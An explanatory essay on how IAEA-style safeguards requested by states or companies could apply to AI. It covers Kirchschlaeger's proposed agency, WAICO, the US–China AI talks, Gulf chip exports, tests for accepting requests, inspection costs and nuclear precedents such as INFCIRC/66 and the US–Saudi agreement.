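# International safeguards on AI agreements and activities at the request of states or companies

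## What safeguards on request are and where the idea comes from

Safeguards are checks by an outside body that declared activities, equipment or materials are used only as their owner has promised. The best-known safeguards are nuclear. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, visit reactors and fuel stores to check whether anyone has diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. Safeguards on request begin only when the parties to an agreement, such as two governments, ask for them, or when a state or company asks for checks on itself. They do not require a universal treaty.

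No international body appears to offer safeguards on request for artificial intelligence (AI). The idea comes from a clause in the IAEA's 1956 founding treaty. The ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger has adapted the clause to AI and extended it to companies.

Suppose a country buys a small research reactor and its uranium fuel from a neighbour, and promises to use them only to make isotopes for its hospitals. The seller wants to know that the buyer is keeping its promise, but the buyer would rather not let the seller's officials into its laboratory, so they ask the IAEA to inspect instead. The buyer gives the IAEA a declaration of what it has and does, including the number of fuel elements, the building they are in and what they are for. Inspectors count the elements and compare the count with the operator's books. This tests the declaration's correctness, which is whether what the buyer declared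 is true. Its completeness, which is whether the buyer declared everything it should have, is much harder to test, because a count in one building gives no information about an undeclared second building.

The sale and the safeguards on it are set out in two different documents. The sale is an "arrangement", meaning any bilateral or multilateral agreement between states, binding or not, to which safeguards might attach. It settles what the buyer owes the seller, but the IAEA is not a party to it and gains no right of entry from it. That right comes from a safeguards agreement, a separate legal text that grants the inspecting body access and sets the limits of that access.

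Safeguards of this kind are item-specific, meaning they cover only listed facilities, equipment or materials, in this case one reactor and its fuel. Comprehensive safeguards cover all relevant material and activities in a state, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept them. A state makes a voluntary offer when it offers facilities for inspection without a treaty obliging it to do so.

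In an AI case, the fuel might be replaced by chips in a data centre or by compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure amounts of compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). The site might well belong to a company, in which case the host state, where the site or the company is located, would also be involved.

### The clause of 1956

Article III of the IAEA's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) lists what the Agency may do. The fifth item, Article III.A.5, provides for safeguards in three situations.

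Under the longest part, the Agency is to apply safeguards to the nuclear materials, services, equipment, facilities and information that it supplies, or that a state receives at the Agency's request or under its supervision or control, so that nobody uses them "in such a way as to further any military purpose". Under Article IX, members may place fissionable material at the Agency's disposal, and the Agency may keep it in depots and have it delivered to other members. Safeguards apply in these cases without anyone having to ask for them.

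The part of the sentence after the semicolon covers requests. The Agency may apply safeguards "at the request of the parties, to any bilateral or multilateral arrangement", such as the reactor sale. It may also apply them, at a single state's request, to any of that state's activities "in the field of atomic energy", even without a sale, partner or prior agreement.

The list opens with the words "The Agency is authorized", so the Agency may accept a request, but nothing in the clause obliges it to. The military-purpose test appears only in the first half of the clause, which covers supplied goods, and the half about requests contains no test of its own. What a requested check should establish therefore depends on the meaning of "safeguards" in the first half and on the terms that the parties settle with the Agency.

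The next item, Article III.A.6, uses the same formula for the Agency's safety standards, which protect health, life and property. The Agency may apply them to operations under an arrangement when the parties ask, and to a state's own nuclear activities when that state asks. So the request formula was already a general way of making an international body's expertise available in 1956, and keeping things out of weapons programmes was only one use for it. This precedent is relevant to promises about the safety of an AI system that have nothing to do with arms.

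### Kirchschlaeger's version for AI

Kirchschlaeger's *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA* (2024) proposes an agency that would be both a platform for technical cooperation and a global regulator. The UN General Assembly would elect its director general and board. Two lines in the list of the agency's rights and responsibilities closely follow Article III.A.5 of the Statute. One, on arrangements, repeats the Statute word for word. The other would let a state or a non-state actor, such as a company, request safeguards on any of its own "data-based systems activities". The list has no counterpart to the Statute's provision on supplied goods.

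"Data-based systems" is Kirchschlaeger's term for what most people call artificial intelligence. In the clause, it replaces atomic energy as the field covered. Atomic energy depends on a few materials that inspectors can weigh and count, but a data-based system is largely software, which people can copy. Taken literally, the term also covers a good deal of computing that nobody would think of inspecting. Whoever drafts a request will therefore have to specify the systems, chips or training runs it concerns.

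Under the Statute, only a state can request checks on its own activities, so a company that runs a reactor cannot. Kirchschlaeger would also allow requests from any non-state actor. This matters for AI because most development takes place in private companies, as Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, observes. Kirchschlaeger's line does not mention the company's host state, whose visa rules and secrecy laws an inspector would face before reaching the company.

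The largest change is to the purpose of a check. The half of the sentence that contained the military-purpose test is gone, and the neighbouring lines set other aims. The agency is to guarantee respect for human rights in the development, production and deployment of data-based systems, and to ensure that the systems promote peace and further the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. These aims are wider than the Statute's and far harder to inspect for. An inspector with a list of fuel elements can report that one is missing, but competent judges may disagree about whether a program that sorts job applications respects human rights. The idea could still work, because nothing in the two request lines prevents parties who ask for safeguards from writing a narrower test into their own agreement, such as that a data centre has trained no model above a stated number of FLOP.

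The lines on requests sit in a list whose other entries are mostly compulsory. The agency would have the right to:

- permit or prohibit research and development projects, and decide which systems may enter the market, on the model of drug approval;
- examine the design, development, production and deployment of systems, and request operating records;
- require reports on how systems bear on human rights, peace and sustainability;
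- send in inspectors or members of "enforcement committees", with access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose occupation involves the systems;
- where a state or company fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time, call for the disconnection and deactivation of the system, levy fines as a percentage of the state's annual budget or the company's profit before tax, and suspend the offender's rights of membership.

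Kirchschlaeger's proposed agency could also report non-compliance to the UN's member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The inspectors' right of access closely follows Article XII of the IAEA Statute, while the fines are his own addition. He thinks disconnection is practicable because every data-based system needs electricity and a flow of data, and leaves traces while it runs. This is reasonable for a known system in a known building, but a copy elsewhere could run on another power supply, and the operator initially holds the traces.

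States or companies might still request checks from an agency that can inspect without being asked. Two parties may want it to check a promise stricter or more specific than its general rules, or a state that has not joined may want an inspection. The proposal's list of rights does not specify how the provisions on requests relate to the compulsory powers. But a body could have only the power to answer requests, and states could set up such a body without first agreeing on a universal regime.

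The proposal's lists of rights, enforcement measures and organs do not include the procedure such a body would need for handling requests. They do not specify who would receive a request, the grounds for refusing one, any deadline, who would pay or how the checks would end. The closest provision is for a set of advisory groups, which would act as consulting bodies for states and non-state actors. Article III.A.5 of the IAEA Statute lacks these details too, but Article XI sets out a procedure for a related kind of request. A member that wants the IAEA's help with a nuclear project must explain the project's purpose and extent. The Board of Governors, a council of member states, then considers the request, and the Agency may send qualified people to examine the project on site.

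The last section of Kirchschlaeger's article is titled "Broad Global Support for IDA", but the agency remains a proposal in 2026. An agency with powers to fine governments would probably need a founding treaty, and Magliveras, writing in August 2026, found no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

### Voluntary at what moment?

People may call a check voluntary because nobody had to enter into it, because the inspected party can refuse inspectors, or because that party can withdraw at any time. A party can have one of these freedoms without the others.

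A request for safeguards is voluntary in law but may be less so in practice. No rule obliges the buyer of the research reactor to call in the IAEA, but the seller may refuse to sell unless the buyer does, and a government can put similar pressure on a company. The legal point still matters because it determines where the inspectors' rights come from. Here they come from the party's own consent and extend no further than that consent, whereas in a compulsory system they come from a general rule that applies whether or not the party agrees.

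A state chooses whether to enter into a safeguards agreement, but once the agreement is in force, the state must give inspectors the access it promised, even when it would prefer not to. Under Article III.D of the IAEA Statute, the Agency must observe the sovereign rights of states, but "subject to" the Statute and to the terms of its agreements with them. A state can therefore hardly cite its sovereignty to refuse access that it granted as a sovereign. By contrast, a company that invites auditors in without a binding agreement can end their access at any time.

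The terms for withdrawal can vary most. An agreement may allow a party to leave at will, or after a period of notice, or not at all while the reactor or data centre exists. One recent model is the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states signed in Shanghai in July 2026. Magliveras reports that Article 17 lets a member withdraw on at least a year's written notice, and that obligations that have already arisen under the agreement survive the withdrawal. The article covers membership rather than inspection, but a safeguards agreement could use the same rule. If a party can leave overnight, its partners can see what it is doing now but have no assurance about next week, whereas a year's notice gives them a year to respond.

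Letting states and companies choose whether to take part therefore doesn't weaken the checks that do go ahead. But a check loses most of its purpose if they can refuse an inspector or walk out when a question is awkward.

### Whether any AI body does this now

WAICO is the newest intergovernmental organisation in the field. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that aims to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. Magliveras outlines its functions under Article 3 of the agreement. WAICO is to match supply and demand among its members, build their capacity in AI, and align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also to encourage joint scientific work and open-source development, promote global governance in step with the UN, and cooperate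 with other international organisations. These functions cover only civilian AI and include neither safeguards nor inspection. The closest is the alignment of standards, since inspectors could use common standards as a basis for checks, but none of the functions includes checking compliance with them.

WAICO could perhaps take on this role, but its agreement provides little basis for it. The agreement creates only a Council and a Secretariat, though the Council may set up subsidiary bodies. Article 9 also allows income from "cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that WAICO may sell services to members, non-members or groups of states. Treating a requested check as such a service would be a stretch, because inspectors need a firmer legal basis for a right of access than a clause about the budget. There is also little sign of interest in the role. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a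 report by 孙 and 周 (2026) for the Chinese state news agency, presents the organisation as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will place no unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. A check that a member asks for is compatible with this in principle, since it isn't imposed from outside, but the founders are clearly recruiting members by promising few constraints.

WAICO also barely exists. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia has accepted it by government decree. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports 38 signatories and gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian decree. A third ratification is unconfirmed,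 so the date may apply only to the decree.

The other instruments that Magliveras surveys do not fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act is compulsory regulation, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's Recommendation on AI is not binding. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI had, by his count, no ratifications in August 2026.

That leaves the UN, where the General Assembly adopted terms of reference in August 2025 for two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras, a critic of the UN's efforts, describes both as deliberative bodies and holds that they cannot lead to binding rules. Bodies of this kind would not send inspectors to a data centre, even if a state or company asked for them.

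The June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) also limits their remit to the non-military domain, excluding the development and use of AI for military purposes. The IAEA exists for peaceful uses too, but its inspectors have always had to check whether anything civilian has been diverted to military use. A UN body under that restriction would have trouble checking this for a cluster of AI chips, even if both governments concerned wanted it to.

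## Deciding whether a request can be accepted

Since the IAEA may turn down a request for safeguards, a body for AI would presumably be free to do so too, and would need grounds for it. Article XI of the Statute, on requests for help with nuclear projects, offers a starting point. Before the Board approves a project, it has to consider whether the project is feasible and whether the plans, money and technical staff are adequate, among other matters. For safeguards on AI, five tests would cover similar ground:

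1. Does the body's mandate cover the subject?
2. Have all the necessary parties asked?
3. Does the arrangement contain a promise that inspectors can check?
4. Will the access on offer be enough to support a finding?
5. Are money and staff available for as long as the checks are to last?

Checking the mandate and the parties before access saves work. Lawyers can settle the first two from documents, but judging access takes engineers who know the site, and sending them is pointless if one of the governments hasn't agreed to the request. If a request fails a test, the body can return it with a note of what the parties would have to change. Much of the body's usefulness may lie in these notes, because two governments that try to write down a promise that can be checked soon find out how much they have actually agreed on.

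### Mandate and parties

Differences in terminology can complicate a request. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. The American announcement, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council announcing one for "AI incidents". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. The San Francisco Declaration, a supply-chain pact that the United States and nine partners signed that November, addresses the difference in a footnote,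 reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026): "For some participants, 'super intelligence' refers to 'artificial intelligence.'"

Diplomats can accept this, but an inspecting body can't, because its founding text will use one term and its lawyers must know whether that term covers the request. The parties can avoid the problem by naming hardware, sites or models in the request instead of using either term.

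Military use is a harder obstacle. A body with a remit as narrow as those of the UN's two new AI bodies could still look at a civilian data centre, but it would need explicit authority to report any military work it found there.

Under the second test, a request about a sale between two states has to come from both, since a seller cannot consent to an inspection of the buyer's building. If the buyer alone asks, the body may still be able to treat the request as one about the buyer's own activities. But the seller then has no say in the terms, and it may hold records the inspectors need, such as the serial numbers of the chips it shipped.

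In larger groups, requiring every member to request safeguards gives each one a veto. Three members of a ten-state pact could avoid a veto by writing a short side agreement among themselves and requesting safeguards on that. The body would then have to make clear that its findings concern only those three states and not the pact.

### From "human control" to a claim that inspectors can check

War on the Rocks (2026), an American security journal, reports that the Chinese government's account of the September meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Nobody could inspect for compliance with that statement, because it doesn't specify which systems it covers, who the humans are, what they must be able to do or what would count as a failure. Two governments could sign it in good faith and mean quite different things.

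The two countries made a more specific promise in 2024 when, according to the same journal, they agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi moved some way towards that specificity when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This covers military decisions specifically, but "involved" and "major" are still undefined, and the evidence of compliance would lie inside military command systems that neither country is likely to open to inspection.

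For a commitment to be checkable, the parties have to settle which systems it covers, what a person must do, what record that leaves and what counts as a breach. A civilian version might read: at site Y, no model on the attached list may alter its own training code unless a named employee has approved the change, and the operator keeps all approvals for a year. An inspector can sample the code changes and look for the matching approvals. A change without an approval is a breach, even if the parties disagree about what "control" means.

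Rewriting a claim of human control as a claim that a person approved each change loses some of its meaning. An employee who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each, yet the approval records will look perfect. An inspector who checks them has confirmed only that a person clicked to approve each change, which is much less than most people mean by human control. The parties may still find the narrower claim useful, as long as they don't describe it as human control.

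"No more than X chips at site Y" needs much less work, because an inspector can count the chips on the day of the visit. The parties must say which chips are included, whether that covers spares in a storeroom, and where the site ends. As with the reactor fuel, the inspector would not count chips in a second building.

"No training run above Z FLOP" addresses people's worries more directly than a limit on hardware ownership, because it restricts the training of large models. But training takes weeks or months, and an inspector has to reconstruct it from records. The parties also have to define a run, because a developer might train a model in stages or across several sites and claim that each part stayed below the limit.

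A limit on chips can support a limit on compute. Suppose site Y has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the compute limit Z is 10²⁶ FLOP. At full speed the whole site performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it would take about 58 days to reach Z. At 40 per cent of full speed, which is more realistic for training, it would take about 145 days. If the chip count is right, at least one monthly visit would fall during any run that breaks the limit at that site. Whether the inspector would recognise the run during the visit depends on the methods of measuring compute.

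To judge whether it would have enough access, the body can ask what inspectors would see if the promise were false, and whether the parties would let them see it. If the chip limit were broken, inspectors would see extra racks, so they need to enter every hall at the site, including those the operator describes as storage. To check the limit on compute, they would need records of jobs and power use, which the operator's customers may regard as confidential. If the operator offers only a summary prepared by its own staff, the body can do little more than repeat it, and should decline the request.

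### Four current arrangements

The table below applies the tests to four arrangements. It assumes a body whose mandate covers civilian AI and the hardware that runs it.

| | US–China dialogue and incident channel | US chip deals with Gulf states | San Francisco Declaration | Joint testing by national institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Exchange views, set up a channel for incidents, keep AI under human control | Keep exported chips secure and report on them | Protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure | Work together on testing methods |
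| Who checks now | Nobody | US Commerce Department | No joint checker; each state enforces its own policies | Institutes test models; nobody checks a promise |
| Mandate | Civilian incidents only | Yes, for civilian data centres | In part: ports and energy networks go beyond AI | Yes |
| Who would have to ask | Both governments | The United States and the Gulf state | All ten signatories, or a few with a side agreement | The model's developer or its host state |
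| Checkable promise | Not yet | Yes, if the parties share the terms | Not before the signatories agree on a list | None so far |
| Access | No offer | Possible at known sites | No offer | Up to the developer |
| Money and staff | No known budget | Modest cost per site | No known budget for checks | Skilled staff on national budgets |

The US–China agreement has attracted the most attention and would fail most clearly. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, to hold the next exchange by November, and to set up the channel. An analysis in War on the Rocks notes that none of this includes verification or enforcement, and classes the commitments as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) noted in September that the announcement left open which incidents would justify an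 alert and what information each side would share.

Little of this had changed by mid-November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters' sources, reported that the alert mechanism was not yet operating and that the governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

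The Shenzhen meeting ended without a major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout pledged greater cooperation on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi again called for AI to remain under human control.

A small request might still be accepted. Both governments could ask a body to place test calls on the channel at random hours and to keep a time-stamped copy of each alert, so that neither side could later dispute when it arrived. That would establish whether the channel works, but it would again leave open the much more important question of completeness, which is whether each government had reported every incident it should have.

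The Gulf deals are most like the reactor sale because they have a seller, a buyer and goods that inspectors can count. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE committed to aligning its national security rules with American ones, including protections against the diversion of US technology. That November the US Commerce Department authorised exports to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting conditions. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses such exports and can send officials to check where the chips are.

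Washington may see no need to share that job, because it has its own inspectors and can stop selling. The buyer has more reason to want an outside body, as the buyer of the reactor did. That body would have to see the licence conditions, which US export law generally keeps confidential.

A request would need a promise about who uses the chips as well as one about where they are. A customer abroad can rent chips that never leave Abu Dhabi, and even a perfect count of the chips would not reveal this. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times.

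The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration affirm "that the safeguarding of these sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared endeavor". Safeguarding here means protection against theft, smuggling and hostile control, not inspections to check whether the signatories keep their own promises. The text contains no clause on checking. The signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some early reports listed only nine, including NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, which drew on the Financial Times and left out Singapore.

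The declaration defines what its signatories want to protect and proposes five working groups, including one on supply-chain security hubs. The signatories also plan to draw up a joint list of critical technologies, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*. With such a list, they could replace a general aim with a promise that can be checked, for example that no listed machine leaves a given port without a licence. The pact is part of Pax Silica, a wider US-led initiative on technology supply chains. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that critics have called the initiative non-binding and unfocused.

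*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the little-known outlet Bureaucracy Times, mentions a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama and a proposed $250 million fund. The cargo project is the closest thing to a check, but it would test what shippers declare, and only indirectly what governments do. The article leaves open how the signatories will finance and monitor their commitments.

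A global body would also face a political difficulty. VOA reports that China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groupings. If China sat on the body's board, it would have little reason to approve spending on a pact it regards as aimed at itself.

Joint testing by national AI institutes fails for the opposite reason to the US–China agreement. The institutes have the skills to check a promise, but they have no promise to check. Institutes from ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union but not China, formed a network in November 2024. They first tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model together, then moved on in 2025 to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The institutes mainly learn from these exercises how much their results depend on details of method. For safeguards, a developer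 would first have to make a definite claim about a model, such as that it refuses a stated class of requests at a stated rate, and then give the testers the version it sells.

### What checking has cost, and who paid

Article XIV of the IAEA Statute treats the cost of safeguards on an arrangement as an administrative expense. The Board deducts whatever the Agency can recover from the parties under their safeguards agreement, and all members share the rest on a scale modelled on the UN's. Those who request safeguards may therefore pay all, some or none of the cost.

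In the mid-2020s the Agency spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards for about 190 states. Most of these states have little or no nuclear material, so the average cost per state is not a useful guide. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six powers and the European Union is a better one, because its parties asked the Agency to verify a specific set of commitments. The Agency estimated that this would cost €9.2 million a year on top of ordinary safeguards in Iran.

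The Board authorised that work "subject to the availability of funds", and funding was not assured. In August 2015 the Agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, warned that the money for monitoring Iran under the preceding interim deal, about €800,000 a month, would run out by the end of September. Although the sum was small compared with what was at stake, the Agency had to rely on voluntary contributions from member states to keep the work going. The regular budget later took over part of the cost.

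The budgets of national AI institutes show what technical staff cost. The British institute has had about £66 million a year, roughly half of what the IAEA spends on safeguards worldwide. The US Congress provided $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 financial year, and Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its institute. These budgets pay for research and model testing. An inspecting body would also need people who know data centres, and would compete for them with the companies it inspects.

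Checks on a few sites would still be cheap compared with the hardware. If the 20,000 chips at site Y cost $30,000 each, they are worth $600 million. A programme as expensive as the one in Iran, at about $10 million a year, would add less than 2 per cent of that annually, and counting chips in one building should cost far less. The parties to a chip deal can therefore afford to pay, but a body funded by such fees could come to depend on its customers. It would be safer to collect the fees for the full term before the first inspection, so that nobody can end an awkward inquiry by withholding a payment.

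### Should the body accept a weak request?

Suppose both governments ask for safeguards on "human control", and the body agrees because it wants to be useful. Its staff hold interviews, read policies and report that they found no breach. They could hardly have found one, because nobody had defined "human control". Newspapers will still report that international inspectors have confirmed human control of AI, and the governments will have used the body's name to support a promise it never checked. A body should expect vague requests like this to be the most common kind, because a vague promise requires nothing of the requester and approval brings just as much public credit.

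Rivals can still gain from checks that fall well short of proof, provided everyone can read what the checks left out. The history reviewed in War on the Rocks gives this some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 without inspectors, and Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Regular exchanges also show each side what normal behaviour looks like, so a departure from it can serve as an early warning. But according to the same analysis, such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information on its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Negotiating them can also become an end in itself.

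The reply justifies narrow checks, but not checks on vague promises. If a body reports that it counted the chips at site Y on 3 May, and that it didn't look at other sites or at what the chips were running, a rival government has a definite fact it can use. A finding on "human control" contains no such fact, so listing its limits wouldn't make it useful. A body should therefore accept a promise only if it can check it, even if that means accepting a small promise and sending back a large one from more powerful governments.

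Foreign ministries will read the annex that sets out the limits, but most customers and voters won't, and a company's press office has no reason to quote it. The body could make it a condition of acceptance that anyone who cites the result must also cite the limits, and that the body may publicly correct those who don't.

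## Drawing up safeguards for an agreement between states

Once a body has accepted a request about an arrangement between two states, both governments conclude a separate safeguards agreement with it. In this agreement, the state that holds the goods makes the same commitments to the body that it made to its partner, and lets the body check whether it keeps them.

If the sale contract alone barred the buyer of the research reactor from diverting fuel, only the seller could complain of a breach, and it might overlook one to keep the buyer's business. Once the buyer has made the same promise to the IAEA, the Agency's Board can take up a breach without asking the seller. The seller usually signs the agreement with the IAEA as well, because it has to report what it ships and stop doing its own inspections.

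### The rights in Article XII.A

Article XII.A of the IAEA Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lists what the Agency may do once the parties have asked for safeguards. It may examine the design of equipment and facilities, set health and safety measures, require the state to keep operating records, and call for progress reports. It may approve how the state chemically processes used fuel, the step that separates out plutonium. It may also send inspectors, chosen after consulting the state, who have access to all relevant places, data and staff. Government officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

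The Agency has these rights only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement". In the reactor sale, it could examine the reactor's design but not the hospital's patient files. If the buyer ships its used fuel back to the seller, the Agency does not need the right to approve chemical processing. In an AI arrangement, inspectors would need floor plans and delivery notes to check a limit on chips, and would also need records of computing jobs to check a limit on compute. They would not need to read the training data for either limit.

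Article XII.A does not specify who decides what is relevant. In practice the Board and the states settle this before they sign, so inspectors can cite the agreed text instead of arguing about relevance on site. But inspectors may have no access to anything the negotiators failed to foresee.

### INFCIRC/66, the standard text

Because negotiating every right afresh for every reactor would have taken years, the Agency adopted standard rules in 1965, known by their document number, INFCIRC/66. It extended them in 1966 and 1968 to plants that process fuel. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1968 version. The rules are binding only once a safeguards agreement incorporates them, which it can do by reference. Under the rules, the Agency will take over safeguards from two states only if the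 principles and procedures are "essentially consistent" with its own. An AI body would need a similar minimum standard, or two powerful governments could ask it to endorse safeguards that require almost nothing.

The Statute gives inspectors a broad right of access, and INFCIRC/66 limits how often they can use it for routine inspections. The maximum number of routine inspections of a reactor depends on "effective kilograms", a measure of how useful its material would be for a bomb. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A research reactor with 5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent has 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 effective kilograms. A power reactor with 80 tonnes enriched to 3 per cent has 80,000 × 0.03² = 72 effective kilograms.

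The Agency sets the maximum number of routine inspections by the largest of three figures, which are the amount of material in the facility, the amount that passes through in a year, and the amount the reactor could produce in a year. Up to one effective kilogram, there are no routine inspections. Above that, the maximum rises from one a year to 12, and above 60 effective kilograms the Agency has access at all times. If fuel inventory is the largest figure for both reactors, the small one gets no routine inspections and the Agency can inspect the large one on any day. The Agency can still make special inspections of either if it has questions about a report or something unforeseen happens.

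A body that inspects data centres could weight chips by performance in the same way. Then 20,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would count the same as 200,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁴, so an operator could not escape inspection by buying more but weaker chips, or fewer but stronger ones.

Other rules protect the operator. The Agency may request only the design information it needs and must carry out no more inspections than necessary. Inspectors may not run the facility or give orders to its staff. Only the Board, by explicit decision, can ask a state to stop building or operating a facility. These limits probably helped the system as much as its powers did, because governments that feared foreign inspectors in their laboratories could read in advance how far the inspections would intrude.

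### How suppliers handed over their inspections

Before the IAEA had many inspectors, American officials inspected the reactors and fuel the United States sold abroad, as its early nuclear cooperation agreements allowed. Buyers resented these inspections, and a country that distrusted both the United States and the buyer had little reason to believe the results.

In September 1963 the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed the first agreement to transfer such inspections to the Agency. It predated INFCIRC/66 and relied on the Agency's narrower 1961 rules. When the two countries signed a new cooperation agreement in 1968, they also signed a new safeguards agreement with the Agency. Canada and Britain also had the Agency take over inspections of what they sold to Japan.

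Under transfer agreements, the two governments typically notified the Agency of each shipment, the Agency added it to an inventory, and inspectors checked the items listed. Because the seller and the buyer both reported, a missing shipment would show up as a mismatch between their notices.

The United States suspended its inspection rights under these agreements only for as long as, and to the extent that, the Agency's safeguards served the same purpose. It also kept controls other than inspection. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a research and advocacy group in Washington, the Atomic Energy Act still requires a partner to get American consent before passing material on to a third country or enriching it. The United States can also demand its goods back if a partner without nuclear weapons sets off a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement.

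The agreement on Tarapur, a power station north of Mumbai with two American reactors, shows that such a transfer can hold well while covering little of a state's nuclear activity. India, the United States and the IAEA signed it in January 1971 to apply safeguards to the reactors and fuel supplied under a 1963 cooperation agreement. India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Agency had no general right to inspect its other nuclear activities. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a different reactor. Canada had supplied that reactor and the IAEA did not safeguard it, so inspections at Tarapur could be accurate and still give no warning of the test.

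The safeguards also outlasted the deal that led to them. The United States stopped supplying fuel in the early 1980s, and France took over. When the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, India concluded a new safeguards agreement directly with the IAEA, and inspectors stayed at the station. But this depended on India's willingness to sign, which is a weak guarantee for a reactor that can run for half a century.

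### The US–Saudi agreement

In July 2026 the American and Saudi energy ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement and, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) confirms, an accompanying bilateral safeguards agreement. Gulf News' *UN watchdog welcomes safeguards in US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement* reports that the two governments formally turned to the IAEA in October, with the safeguards text already finished, and asked it to take the steps needed to implement safeguards. The IAEA's Board approved the text in November, according to diplomats quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Signing before approaching the safeguards body is quicker, but it leaves that body little room to improve the terms.

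Saudi Arabia already has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, signed on 16 June 2005 according to the IAEA's *INFCIRC/746* (2009), although press reports call it recent. The agreement did little at first because Saudi Arabia also had a small quantities protocol. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* explains that such a protocol suspends most of the safeguards procedures for states with limited nuclear activities. Saudi Arabia rescinded the protocol with effect from 31 December 2024, according to an IAEA statement published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

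The kingdom has refused to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives the Agency more information and, above all, access to places the state has not declared. The Agency drew up the 1997 model text after Iraq and North Korea had shown how much a state could hide from inspectors who saw only declared material. The Arms Control Association counts 144 states that have ratified an additional protocol.

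The US–Saudi text offers part of this at "covered sites". All conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing under the deal, and the related research, must take place at such a site. Saudi Arabia has 180 days to give the IAEA a list of the sites, a description of each building used for the joint work, details of its nuclear imports from the United States, and a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. It must update this information every year. Inspectors may go anywhere on a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there, and may take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of material that people have handled. The notice periods are the same as in the Additional Protocol, so some opponents overstate their case when they say the deal lacks snap inspections.

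The stronger objection is that the arrangement would not authorise access to undeclared sites, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out (FDD, 2026). If a visit leaves a question unresolved, the two governments agree to consult the Agency immediately on how to resolve it. The Arms Control Association infers that Saudi Arabia would not have to open any other buildings, and adds that the text also seems not to cover uranium mining and milling that the kingdom does alone.

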